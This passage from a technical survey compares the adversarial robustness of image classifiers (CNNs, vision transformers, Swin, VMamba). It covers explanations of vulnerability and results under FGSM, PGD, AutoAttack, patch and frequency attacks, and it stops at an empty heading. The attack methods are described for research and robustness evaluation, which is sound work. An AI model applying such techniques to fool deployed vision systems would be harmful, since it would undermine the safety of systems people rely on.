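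The proof assumes that the weights are random and independent with the standard variance, that units output zero for half of their inputs regardless of the weights, and that every input connects to the output through a similar set of paths. Fully connected networks and plain CNNs roughly satisfy these conditions before training. The theorem does not cover residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, or vision transformers, whose attention layers multiply activations by one another.

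Training breaks the assumption of independent weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, then trained similar CNNs with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the sum of absolute gradient entries grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability to PGD rose with it. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on image size and eventually removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the same point.

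One design choice that did make a difference was average pooling, which replaces each block of n neighboring values with their mean. Its fixed weights shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n. In theory, the gradients of a CNN that reduced its images only by average pooling would not grow with image size. In tests on CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than equally accurate networks that shrank the image in other ways, but the benefit was smaller than the theory predicted.

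### The boundary-tilting objection

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin object that the linear argument accounts for the change in the score, w·δ, but not for the score itself, w·x. When a larger image shows the same object, w·x can grow with n as fast as w·δ, in which case the extra pixels don't help the attacker. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and at 200 × 200, with some noise added. Getting 99 percent of the digits misclassified took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, even though the larger images had about 50 times as many pixels.

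A simple case shows how this result and the CIFAR-10 experiment can both hold, although they appear to conflict. Suppose someone enlarges an image by copying each pixel into a block of b × b pixels. A linear classifier can keep its scores and robustness by splitting each weight equally among the b² copies. Tanay and Griffin's classifier penalized large weights, which favors this solution. Without such a penalty, a classifier that starts from random weights does not reach it, because the copies always have equal values, so training changes their weights by equal amounts and the random differences between the weights remain. Those differences have no effect on clean images, but an attacker can exploit them by changing the copies separately.

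Tanay and Griffin point out that real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and that a classifier's boundary can tilt along the low-variance directions without affecting its accuracy. For example, suppose one class has x₁ = 1, the other has x₁ = −1, and x₂ is always within 0.001 of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ is always right, and so is one that uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂. An attacker has to move x₁ by more than 1 to fool the first classifier, but can fool the second by moving x₂ by little more than 0.01.

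They also show that linearity alone doesn't produce adversarial examples. They made two classes of images. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. Changing an image along the classifier's gradient turned the right half from black through gray to white, so the image looked like the other class by the time its label changed.

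As Tanay and Griffin weakened the penalty on large weights, the angle between their digit classifier and one that simply compares an image with the average 3 and the average 7 rose from about 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at intermediate angles. When the penalty was weakest, the classifier overfitted and small, noise-like perturbations could fool it. Tanay and Griffin suggest that overfitting makes deep networks fragile in the same way, but their experiments involve only linear classifiers.

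### How linear the path of an attack is

Many networks are made entirely of linear pieces, because each hidden unit outputs either its weighted sum or zero. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a way to find every point on a line where such a network switches from one piece to another. They applied it to the line between an image and its FGSM version. If the network were linear over that distance, the whole line would lie in one piece.

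The lines crossed many pieces. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many per unit of length as a line in a random direction. Crossing into a new piece matters little if the gradient hardly changes, so the researchers also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average error between them was over 250 percent. The researchers conclude that the central assumption of the linear account is false.

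Their result rules out the strict version of the account, in which the gradient stays the same all the way to the adversarial example. But small effects can still add up when the gradient changes considerably. If only 60 percent of its signs still match the attacker's step, the matching inputs outnumber the others by 20 percent of the total. In the illustration for a 224 × 224 image, the score then moves by 0.30, more than 70 times the typical effect of random noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, with a budget of 0.5 percent of the pixel range, the average size of a CNN's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost exactly, regardless of which of several training methods they used.

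The claim that networks are fragile because they are too linear is harder to defend. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained for robustness crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones, so they were also more linear. Large gradients therefore explain fragility better than linearity does, since a linear function is fragile only when its weights are large.

### Fragile features that predict the label

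*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that training produces large gradients in directions people can't see because those directions help the network classify ordinary images. For example, if photographs of cats tend to contain a faint texture that photographs of dogs lack, a network trained only for accuracy will use the texture. An attacker can then add it to a photograph of a dog so that the network classifies it as a cat.

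They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label on unmodified inputs, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training favors features that help predict the label, whether or not they are robust.

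To find out whether networks really use such features, they built a training set in which only fragile features pointed to the given label:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50, a residual CNN with 50 layers, on the original images.
2. For each image they picked another label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and used PGD to perturb the image until the network gave that label. On CIFAR-10 the L2 budget was 0.5.
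3. They stored the perturbed image under the new label. To a person, it was a dog labeled "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

When they picked the new labels at random, the new network classified 63.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet it reached 87.9 percent. Some visible features might have contributed to these results, because the perturbation could have made them slightly more typical of the new label. So they ran a stricter version, in which every image of one class received the same wrong label. Visible features were then consistently paired with the wrong label, and a network that relied on them would do badly on the real test set. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on the ImageNet images.

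This is strong evidence that overfitting is not the whole explanation. If the perturbations worked only because of accidents in the first network's training, a second network could not have learned from them to classify new photographs.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features. They built images that reproduced only the features an adversarially trained network had extracted from the originals, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. At an L2 budget of 0.25, the new network's robust accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set was about 48 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for a network trained on the original images. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps did not lower this figure. Full adversarial training reached 82.5 percent, so changing the data produced only part of the benefit.

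Some adversarial examples don't exploit fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Fragile and robust features also aren't sharply separated. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features are small patterns entangled with the robust ones, so they may be less strange than they look.

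A network can also be fragile because of how it stores what it has learned. If it represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their representations must overlap, so a perturbation aimed at one concept also disturbs others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed in synthetic settings that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable. They present this explanation as adding to those based on data and architecture.

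### What the accounts predict about architectures

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem predicts that the architectures it covers are about equally vulnerable at the same image size, and that all of them become more vulnerable as images grow. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) supports the prediction about size. They shrank high-resolution photographs to a range of smaller sizes and attacked several architectures, including models built for robustness. As resolution rose, the attacks needed steadily less distortion to reach a given success rate. Tanay and Griffin's result for digits therefore doesn't carry over to deep networks on photographs.

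The same trend could come from the images rather than the networks. Proofs show that if images were spread evenly enough through a high-dimensional space, almost all of them would lie close to any classifier's decision boundary, and no architecture could be robust. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a share of the space that shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, which violates the assumptions of most of these proofs. They leave open how much of the effect comes from the data and how much from the networks.

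Another geometric explanation is that the inputs a network assigns to a class vary in nearly every dimension of the input space, so every image is close to some of them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that the inputs a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently puts in one class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of that class. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where this dimension was lower. Part of this correlation may come from how the researchers collected the inputs, which was to start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network was confident. A fragile network needs only a small change to become confident, so its samples keep most of the noise's dimensions.

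If boundary tilting were the main cause, an architecture's robustness would depend on how strongly it discourages reliance on low-variance directions, and suitable regularization would make any architecture robust. The evidence for this is mixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training a CNN beyond the point of lowest loss slightly improved its accuracy but greatly reduced its robustness, as one would expect if overfitting were the cause. However, a general penalty on weights is a poor remedy. When Goodfellow and colleagues penalized the first-layer weights of a maxout network, even a very small penalty kept its training error above 5 percent.

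On the fragile-feature account, architectures trained on the same data should share most of their weaknesses, because they can all learn the same faint patterns. Their weaknesses should differ only to the extent that they learn different patterns, such as fine texture or coarse shape. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results from their altered training sets when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the sets. In a comparison of five architectures, those that learned most from the relabeled images were also the easiest to fool with perturbations made using the original ResNet-50.

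Under this account, a change in training can also greatly affect robustness, even when the architecture and the number of inputs stay the same. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.5, Ilyas and colleagues' normally trained ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of zero, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 70.9 percent.

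## Convolutional networks and vision transformers without adversarial training

Most early comparisons found vision transformers harder to fool than CNNs when both had only ordinary training. At perturbation budgets well below one gray level, the difference can be large, but it can grow, shrink or reverse depending on the training and the attack. At a budget of 4/255, a strong attack fools every ordinarily trained model in these comparisons on nearly every image.

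### Overlapping filters and separate patches

ResNet-50, the CNN in most of these tests, begins with filters of 7 × 7 pixels that move across the image two pixels at a time. The filter positions overlap, so changing one pixel affects the results at about a dozen of them. Each later layer combines nearby results, so a single result can depend on opposite corners of the image only after many layers.

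*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a ViT's first layer is also a convolution. Its filters, however, are as large as a patch and move a whole patch at a time, so each pixel affects only one patch's vector. For a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colors, the layer multiplies 768 numbers by a learned matrix W. The attention layer that follows can combine patches from opposite corners of the image.

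Several other designs fall between these two. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer. ConvNeXt is a CNN that borrows features from Swin, including a first layer that processes the image in separate patches. DeiT is a ViT with a training recipe that doesn't need a dataset larger than ImageNet. The letters T, S, B and L after a model's name stand for tiny, small, base and large, and ViT-B/16 is a base-sized ViT with 16-pixel patches.

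### One gradient step and eight

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, attacked ViTs and ResNets on 1,000 ImageNet validation images with an L-infinity budget of one gray level. They used FGSM and an eight-step PGD attack with a step size of one-eighth of a gray level. The eight steps add up to exactly the budget, so a pixel that starts unchanged can use the full budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. PGD was still more effective than FGSM.

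Whether ViTs or ResNets were more robust depended on pre-training, which is training on a larger dataset before fine-tuning on ImageNet. Among models trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, ViTs appeared more robust than ResNets of equal size, especially against PGD. After pre-training on ImageNet-21k's 12.8 million images, ResNets resisted FGSM better and ViTs resisted PGD better. With 300 million pre-training images, robustness to FGSM mostly rose with model size, while robustness to PGD improved little beyond 300 million parameters.

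Bhojanapalli and colleagues think that the ViT's first layer is the likely reason why ViTs do relatively worse against FGSM. That layer turns the pixels x of a patch into a vector z = Wx, so the gradient for those pixels is

∇ₓL = Wᵀ∇_zL

The gradient with respect to a ViT's input patch is a weighted sum of the first layer's filters, each of which covers the whole patch. A single gradient therefore forms a pattern coordinated over a wide area, which makes a one-step attack more effective than on a ResNet. An attack with several steps can build up such a pattern on a ResNet too, so the ViT is no longer at a disadvantage. Consistent with this explanation, perturbations for ViTs line up with the edges of the patches, while those for ResNets are less coherent.

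Some results in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) also fit the explanation. Under FGSM at 8/255, ViT-S kept 11.0 percent accuracy and Swin-T, whose first-layer patches are only 4 × 4 pixels, kept 28.9 percent. But under PGD at 1/255, ViT-S kept 18.7 percent and Swin-T kept 12.6 percent. The two models also differ in attention and training, so patch size may not be the cause.

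The reversal does not appear in every comparison. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, also used FGSM with a budget of one gray level, and found a ViT-B/16 more robust than two ResNet-50s. The attack fooled the ViT, which was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, on 66.3 percent of images. It fooled a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet on 89.4 percent, and another pre-trained on hundreds of millions of photographs on 83.8 percent.

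FGSM is a poor basis for ranking models by robustness. In the same tests, at a budget of 3/255, it fooled ViT-L/16 on 67.3 percent of images and ResNet-50 on 93.9 percent, which made the transformer look much more robust than the CNN. PGD fooled both models on every image.

### Matching size, training and attack

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected to Bhojanapalli and colleagues' finding that ViTs are at least as robust as ResNets. They pointed out that such studies often compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with ViT-B, which has about 86 million, and often trained the models differently. They trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S, which has about 22 million parameters, for 100 passes through ImageNet, and the two reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9 and 76.8 percent.

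AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, a quarter of a gray level, reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 to 17.8 percent and that of the transformer DeiT-S to 22.1 percent. At the standard budget of 4/255, it reduced both to zero.

Even this match was incomplete, because Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with three kinds of data augmentation and ResNet-50 with none of them. Augmentation alters training images to make them more varied, and they used it for DeiT-S because the model overfits without it. They also trained the two models with different optimizers. These differences may account for some or all of the four points.

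Shao and colleagues took the opposite approach. They used published models that the designers had tuned individually, on the grounds that a common recipe can favor one architecture. Their tests on 1,000 images produced much larger differences. The table gives some of their results at a budget of 0.001, as accuracies in percent:

| Model | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 |
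| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 |
| ViT-B/16 with sharpness-aware training | 76.7 | 63.4 | 59.8 |
| Swin-S | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 24.9 | 14.3 |

Under PGD, Swin-S appears clearly more robust than ResNet-50. AutoAttack reverses the order because it lowers Swin-S's accuracy by 32 points and ResNet-50's by only 15. PGD had missed far more adversarial examples for Swin-S than for ResNet-50. Attention alone does not make a model robust, since a transformer ranked below both ResNets.

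Training alone could shift the result by as much as a change of architecture. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The ViT-B/16 trained this way scored 20 points higher under AutoAttack than the standard ViT-B/16, although it had not been pre-trained on a larger dataset. In Shao and colleagues' test, a published DeiT-S that had also learned to imitate a CNN's outputs kept 43.1 percent accuracy. Bai and colleagues' own DeiT-S kept 22.1 percent under the same attack and budget. This 21-point difference is five times the difference that Bai and colleagues found between architectures.

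The evidence on pre-training is also inconsistent. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that larger pre-training sets improved robustness. Shao and colleagues found no such benefit. Two CNNs pre-trained on 100 million and 940 million images kept 6.5 and 8.1 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, less than the two ResNets in the table.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares ViTs and ResNets trained on unlabeled images with the same method. Under a mild PGD attack, ViT-B kept 57.9 percent accuracy and the ResNet 25.7 percent when both were trained with DINO, but 45.1 and 42.4 percent when both were trained with MoCo v3. Under a stronger PGD attack, the DINO models scored 8.6 and 0.2 percent, and the MoCo v3 models 1.1 percent each. The difference in robustness between architectures can therefore depend on which training method they share.

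### Attacks on a few patches

An attacker can change a small area of an image by any amount instead of changing every pixel slightly. This might affect a ViT differently from a CNN because a ViT processes an image patch by patch.

Bai and colleagues tested their two models with the Texture Patch Attack, which covers parts of an image with patches from a prepared dictionary of textures. They allowed four patches covering at most 10 percent of the image. Accuracy fell to 19.7 percent for ResNet-50 and 47.7 percent for DeiT-S. This 28-point gap between the models was far larger than the gap under AutoAttack.

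They suspected the augmentation. One of DeiT-S's three methods, CutMix, pastes part of one training image over another, so the model learns to classify objects that something else partly covers. MixUp blends two whole images, and RandAugment applies random distortions. Bai and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with each combination:

| ResNet-50's augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under patch attack |
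|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| RandAugment | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| MixUp | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| MixUp and CutMix | 77.1 | 39.8 |
| RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| All three | 76.4 | 48.6 |

CutMix alone eliminated the transformer's advantage, and adding RandAugment put ResNet-50 almost five points ahead. With both methods, ResNet-50 also beat DeiT-S when the attacker could use ten patches, by 34.5 to 28.9 percent. The row with all three methods is the fairest comparison because it uses the same augmentation as DeiT-S. The two architectures are less than a point apart in that row, so the original 28-point difference came almost entirely from training.

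All these scores depend on the strength of the attack. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, attacked with a single 16 × 16 pixel square, about half a percent of the image, and used gradients to set its contents. They tried 196 positions that matched the ViT's patches exactly and 169 that straddled four patches each. After 20 steps at every position, they kept the most promising fifth of the positions and continued for another 480 steps.

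Croce and Hein's patch attack left DeiT-S with 0.0 percent accuracy, ResNet-50 with 1.2 percent and XCiT-S, a transformer that also contains convolutions, with 4.1 percent. An earlier patch attack, on different test images, had left DeiT-S with 6.25 percent and ResNet-50 with 24 percent, which suggested that transformers were much more vulnerable to patches than convolutional networks. Their stronger search removed nearly all of that difference. On DeiT-S, adversarial squares aligned with the model's input patches raised the loss much more than squares that straddled them, but both reduced accuracy to zero.

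### Low and high frequencies

A transformer's advantage at small budgets could come from using different kinds of pattern than a convolutional network does. Both images and perturbations can be written as sums of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the image, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies are abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, as in fine texture or sharp edges. To filter a perturbation, a researcher converts it into its frequencies, sets the unwanted ones to zero and converts the rest back into pixels. The researcher then adds the result to the original image.

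Shao and colleagues did this with perturbations from 40-step PGD. Accuracies in percent at a budget of 0.01 were:

| Model | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8 | 33.4 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 59.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| ViT-B/16 behind a ResNet | 79.0 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 75.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

High-frequency changes alone disabled ResNet-50, but ViT-B/16 still classified a third of the images correctly. The last two rows are transformers with extra layers in front that help them pick up local detail. One uses a ResNet, and the other merges neighboring patches step by step. Both had higher clean accuracy than the plain ViT but were about as vulnerable to high-frequency changes as ResNet-50. Shao and colleagues conclude that CNNs learn more of the fine patterns that predict the label but are easily disturbed, much like the fragile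 features Ilyas and colleagues described.

The table's columns are harder to compare with each other than its rows. The low-frequency filter kept a block of 32 × 32 frequencies out of 224 × 224, or 2 percent, and the high-frequency filter kept 192 × 192, about 73 percent. A high-frequency perturbation could therefore do more damage simply because the filter left more of it.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, argue that ordinary pixel attacks are biased against CNNs because they mostly produce high-frequency changes. Their own attack can also alter the waves that add up to form an image. It uses gradients to change the waves' magnitudes (their strengths), their phases (the positions of their peaks) or the pixels, and balances the damage to the classification against the visible distortion.

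Changing pixels was the most effective attack on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, while changing phases was the most effective on two ViTs and Swin-B. At distortions large enough for most attacks to succeed, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to changes in magnitude or phase. This pattern did not hold at very small distortions. DeiT-S behaved more like a ResNet, probably because it was trained partly to imitate a CNN. A version trained without a CNN to imitate was most vulnerable to phase changes, like the other transformers.

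The phase attack distorted mostly low frequencies when it targeted the transformers and mostly high frequencies when it targeted ResNet-50. In another test, Kim and colleagues combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. ViT-B's label matched the photograph that supplied the phases in 33.9 percent of cases, compared with 2.0 percent for ResNet-50, so phase appears to affect the transformer's classifications more.

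In their experiments, the phase attack worked better on ResNet-50 when it could change only high frequencies than when it could change all frequencies. An attack that always found the best perturbation would do at least as well with all frequencies available, so this result suggests that the phase attack sometimes misses it. ResNets may therefore be more vulnerable to phase changes than the comparison indicates.

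Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered whole images instead of perturbations alone. They removed the high frequencies from both clean and attacked images, then restored them gradually and recorded accuracy at each stage. On CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, the CNNs classified clean and attacked images about equally well when only the lowest frequencies were present. As higher frequencies returned, accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40 percent and then fell to zero, so the damage to CNNs came from the middle and high frequencies.

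For ViT-B/16, DeiT-B and Swin-B, accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones even at low frequencies, and the gap grew quickly through the middle range. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns on two other datasets and with FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack. They suggest protecting CNNs by filtering out the harmful frequencies. In their CIFAR-10 tests, this filtering would recover at most about 40 percent accuracy, and an attacker who knew about the filter could aim the perturbation at the frequencies it lets through.

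For plain ViTs, these studies largely agree despite their different methods. Malik and colleagues filtered perturbations as Shao and colleagues had, with a budget of 4/255. ViT-B had 46.5 percent accuracy under high-frequency perturbations and 87.4 percent under low-frequency ones, while ResNet-50 had 28.7 and 91.4 percent. The evidence on Swin is less clear. In these tests, Swin-B had 96.2 percent accuracy under low-frequency perturbations and 24.7 percent under high-frequency ones, almost the same as the CNN ConvNeXt-B, but Chen and colleagues grouped Swin with the transformers that low-frequency perturbations harm.

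Each architecture's frequency preferences explain which perturbations work best against it, but they do not make it robust. Under the full perturbation at 4/255, the accuracy of both ViT-B and ResNet-50 fell to 0.08 percent.

### Visual state-space models

A visual state-space model reads an image as a sequence. VMamba, the best-known example, scans the patches along four paths, horizontally and vertically in both directions. It keeps a running summary h, which it updates at each patch x and uses to compute an output y:

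hₜ = Āhₜ₋₁ + B̄xₜ
yₜ = Chₜ

Ā and B̄ come from learned quantities A and B and a step size Δ, which controls how strongly each new patch changes the summary. VMamba computes B, C and Δ from the image, while A is the same for every image. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of patches for a scan and quadratically for attention.

Du, Li and Xu (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, attacked VMamba and several transformers on ImageNet at a budget of 1/255, using FGSM and five steps of PGD. These are the accuracies in percent:

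| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 76.8 | 42.0 | 23.1 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 33.8 | 7.3 |
| VMamba-T | 82.2 | 48.6 | 28.3 |
| Swin-B | 83.5 | 49.8 | 21.6 |
| VMamba-B | 83.2 | 53.9 | 33.8 |

VMamba was ahead at both sizes, but its lead over Swin under PGD shrank from 21 points for the tiny models to 12 for the base ones. To find out why, Du and colleagues repeated the attack while blocking the gradient through one quantity at a time. An attack that ignores part of the true gradient should normally do worse, and this one did when they blocked B or C. Blocking B raised VMamba-B's accuracy from 33.8 to 41.8 percent, and blocking C raised it to 42.9 percent.

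Blocking Δ had the opposite effect on the larger models, lowering accuracy from 33.8 to 23.2 percent for VMamba-B and from 34.5 to 27.8 percent for VMamba-S. Gradient masking, in which the gradient through Δ misdirects the attack, explains this better than Du and colleagues' interpretation that Δ defends the model. With Δ blocked, VMamba-B's 23.2 percent is close to Swin-B's 21.6. A better attack might lower Swin-B's score too, as AutoAttack did for Swin-S in Shao and colleagues' tests.

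They also found that blocking A changed nothing, and concluded that the attack cannot estimate its gradient. But A does not depend on the image, so no part of the input gradient passes through it, and blocking it could not have had any effect.

Malik and colleagues included CNNs in their comparison. At 1/255, PGD left VMamba-B with 33.1 percent accuracy, ConvNeXt-B with 31.0, ViT-B with 30.9 and Swin-B with 30.1, so VMamba-B led Swin-B by only three points. Among smaller models, VMamba-T kept 24.0 percent, more than ConvNeXt-T or Swin-T but less than ResNet-50's 29.7. At 2/255, VMamba-T kept 5.2 percent, compared with 2.0 for ResNet-50. At 4/255, every model's accuracy was below 1 percent.

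These scores are probably too high. In Benz and colleagues' tests, PGD at the same budget left ResNet-50 with 0.5 percent accuracy, although they used different images and perhaps a different version of the network. Malik and colleagues used a step size of 2/255 for their main PGD attack, which had a budget of 8/255. If they kept that step size for the 1/255 budget, each step was twice the budget, and the attack could only switch pixels between the two limits.

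In their FGSM tests at 8/255, VMamba-B kept 51.2 percent accuracy, far more than under PGD at 1/255, so single-step results can be misleading for this architecture. VMamba-T was more accurate than Swin-T under FGSM (42.9 versus 28.9 percent), but Swin-B was more accurate than VMamba-B (54.8 versus 51.2 percent). PGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all these models almost to zero.

VMamba also did better than transformers against a gradient-based patch attack, at least when Du and colleagues placed the patches at random. With one patch, VMamba-T kept 50.7 percent accuracy, Swin-T 40.3 and DeiT-S 6.6. With four, VMamba-T kept 11.5 percent and Swin-T 2.2, while DeiT-S fell to zero. Patches near the center of the image reduced VMamba's accuracy the most. An attacker who searched for the best position, as Croce and Hein did, would probably lower these scores further.

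### Rankings at larger budgets

Benz and colleagues' tests show how quickly a comparison changes with the attack budget. They ran 20 steps of PGD at five budgets and reported the percentage of images misclassified. The robust accuracies below are 100 minus those percentages. The second column is for a ViT-B/16 that, like the ResNet-50, was trained only on ImageNet.

| Budget | ViT-B/16, pre-trained | ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | ResNet-50 |
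|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7 | 85.6 | 93.0 |
| 0.1/255 | 77.4 | 70.8 | 64.2 |
| 0.3/255 | 36.4 | 31.7 | 13.7 |
| 0.5/255 | 13.5 | 12.9 | 2.1 |
| 1/255 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 3/255 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The pre-trained ViT's lead over ResNet-50 peaks at about 23 points, at a perturbation budget of less than a third of a gray level, and shrinks to two points at one gray level. A study that tested only at one gray level would have found the two models nearly equal.

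Benz and colleagues also observed that at the smallest budget some transformers looked less robust than CNNs. This is largely because they counted an attack as successful even if the model had already misclassified the clean image. At 0.1/255, a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet misclassified 44.9 percent of images, compared with 35.8 percent for ResNet-50. But the ViT misclassified 20.8 percent of clean images and the ResNet only 7.0 percent, so the attack added about 24 percentage points of error to the ViT and 29 to the ResNet.

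The sizes of the shortest successful perturbations are easier to interpret because they do not depend on a chosen budget. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, the average L2 length was 0.468 for the pre-trained ViT-B/16, about a quarter larger than the 0.371 for ResNet-50. If an attacker spread these changes evenly over a 224 × 224 color image, each value would move by 0.31 of a gray level for the ViT and 0.24 for the ResNet, and rounding to 8-bit values would erase both changes.

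The best-supported ranking is that plain ViTs, including DeiT, are somewhat more robust than ResNets at budgets below one gray level. It holds under AutoAttack in Shao and colleagues' tests of published models and, by a much smaller margin, in Bai and colleagues' more closely matched comparison. It does not extend to all transformers, since Swin-S was less robust than the ResNets under AutoAttack. VMamba's lead has less support because the tests used only FGSM, PGD and a patch attack, and one of those tests showed signs of gradient masking.

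None of these rankings holds at 4/255, the standard perturbation budget for ImageNet. Architectures can be compared at that budget only after adversarial training, because without it their accuracy is too low to measure differences.

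## How architecture affects adversarially trained image classifiers

After adversarial training, classifiers keep about 25 to 75 percent accuracy against attacks at the standard budgets. The differences are hard to explain because accuracy also depends on how well the network learns from attacked images. Some architectures fail to learn from them at all under a training recipe that works for others.

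### Capacity

A network needs more capacity, meaning more or wider layers, to resist attacks than to classify clean images. Ordinary training only has to get a single point per image on the correct side of the decision boundary, while adversarial training has to keep the whole box of allowed perturbations around that point on the correct side. This requires a more complicated boundary.

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST, starting with a CNN that had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and then 64 fully connected units. They repeatedly doubled its size and trained each version with a perturbation limit of 0.3. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, although they could classify accurately after ordinary training. No perturbation can change a constant label, so a network too small to be both accurate and robust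 may lose its accuracy entirely. As the networks grew, their loss on attacked images fell.

Three CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench show the effect of size in modern networks. All three come from one paper, and each network was trained on 100 million generated images as well as the real ones. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 58.50 percent for an 18-layer residual network, 63.38 percent for WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers and ten times the standard width), and 66.10 percent for WideResNet-70-16. Clean accuracy rose much less, from 87.35 to 88.74 percent.

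The pattern is similar on ImageNet. The small, medium and large versions of XCiT, the transformer that also contains convolutions, have robust accuracies of 41.78, 45.24 and 47.60 percent at 4/255 on RobustBench. The large version is more robust than the medium one but slightly less accurate on clean images.

### Training against a one-step attack

Mądry and colleagues also trained their networks against FGSM. With large perturbation budgets, the networks learned to classify FGSM's adversarial images but did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD.

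FGSM gives the network only one perturbation per image at each stage of training, always at a corner of the allowed box. It computes that perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal the label, an effect known as label leaking. A network can then lower its training loss by recognizing FGSM's patterns, without becoming robust elsewhere in the box. In the earlier two-value example, FGSM lands on (1, 1), where the loss is low. Training on that point would not lower the peak near (1, 0.125), which PGD almost reaches.

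At small perturbation budgets the loss is closer to linear, and training with a single attack step does much less harm. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained a CNN with a budget of 4/255 for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). Its robust accuracy was 46.4 percent with one step of APGD per batch and 47.5 percent with two. In a 300-epoch run, a third step added 0.7 points. The gains are small for such a large increase in computation, and most ImageNet researchers use one to three steps.

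### Smooth activation functions

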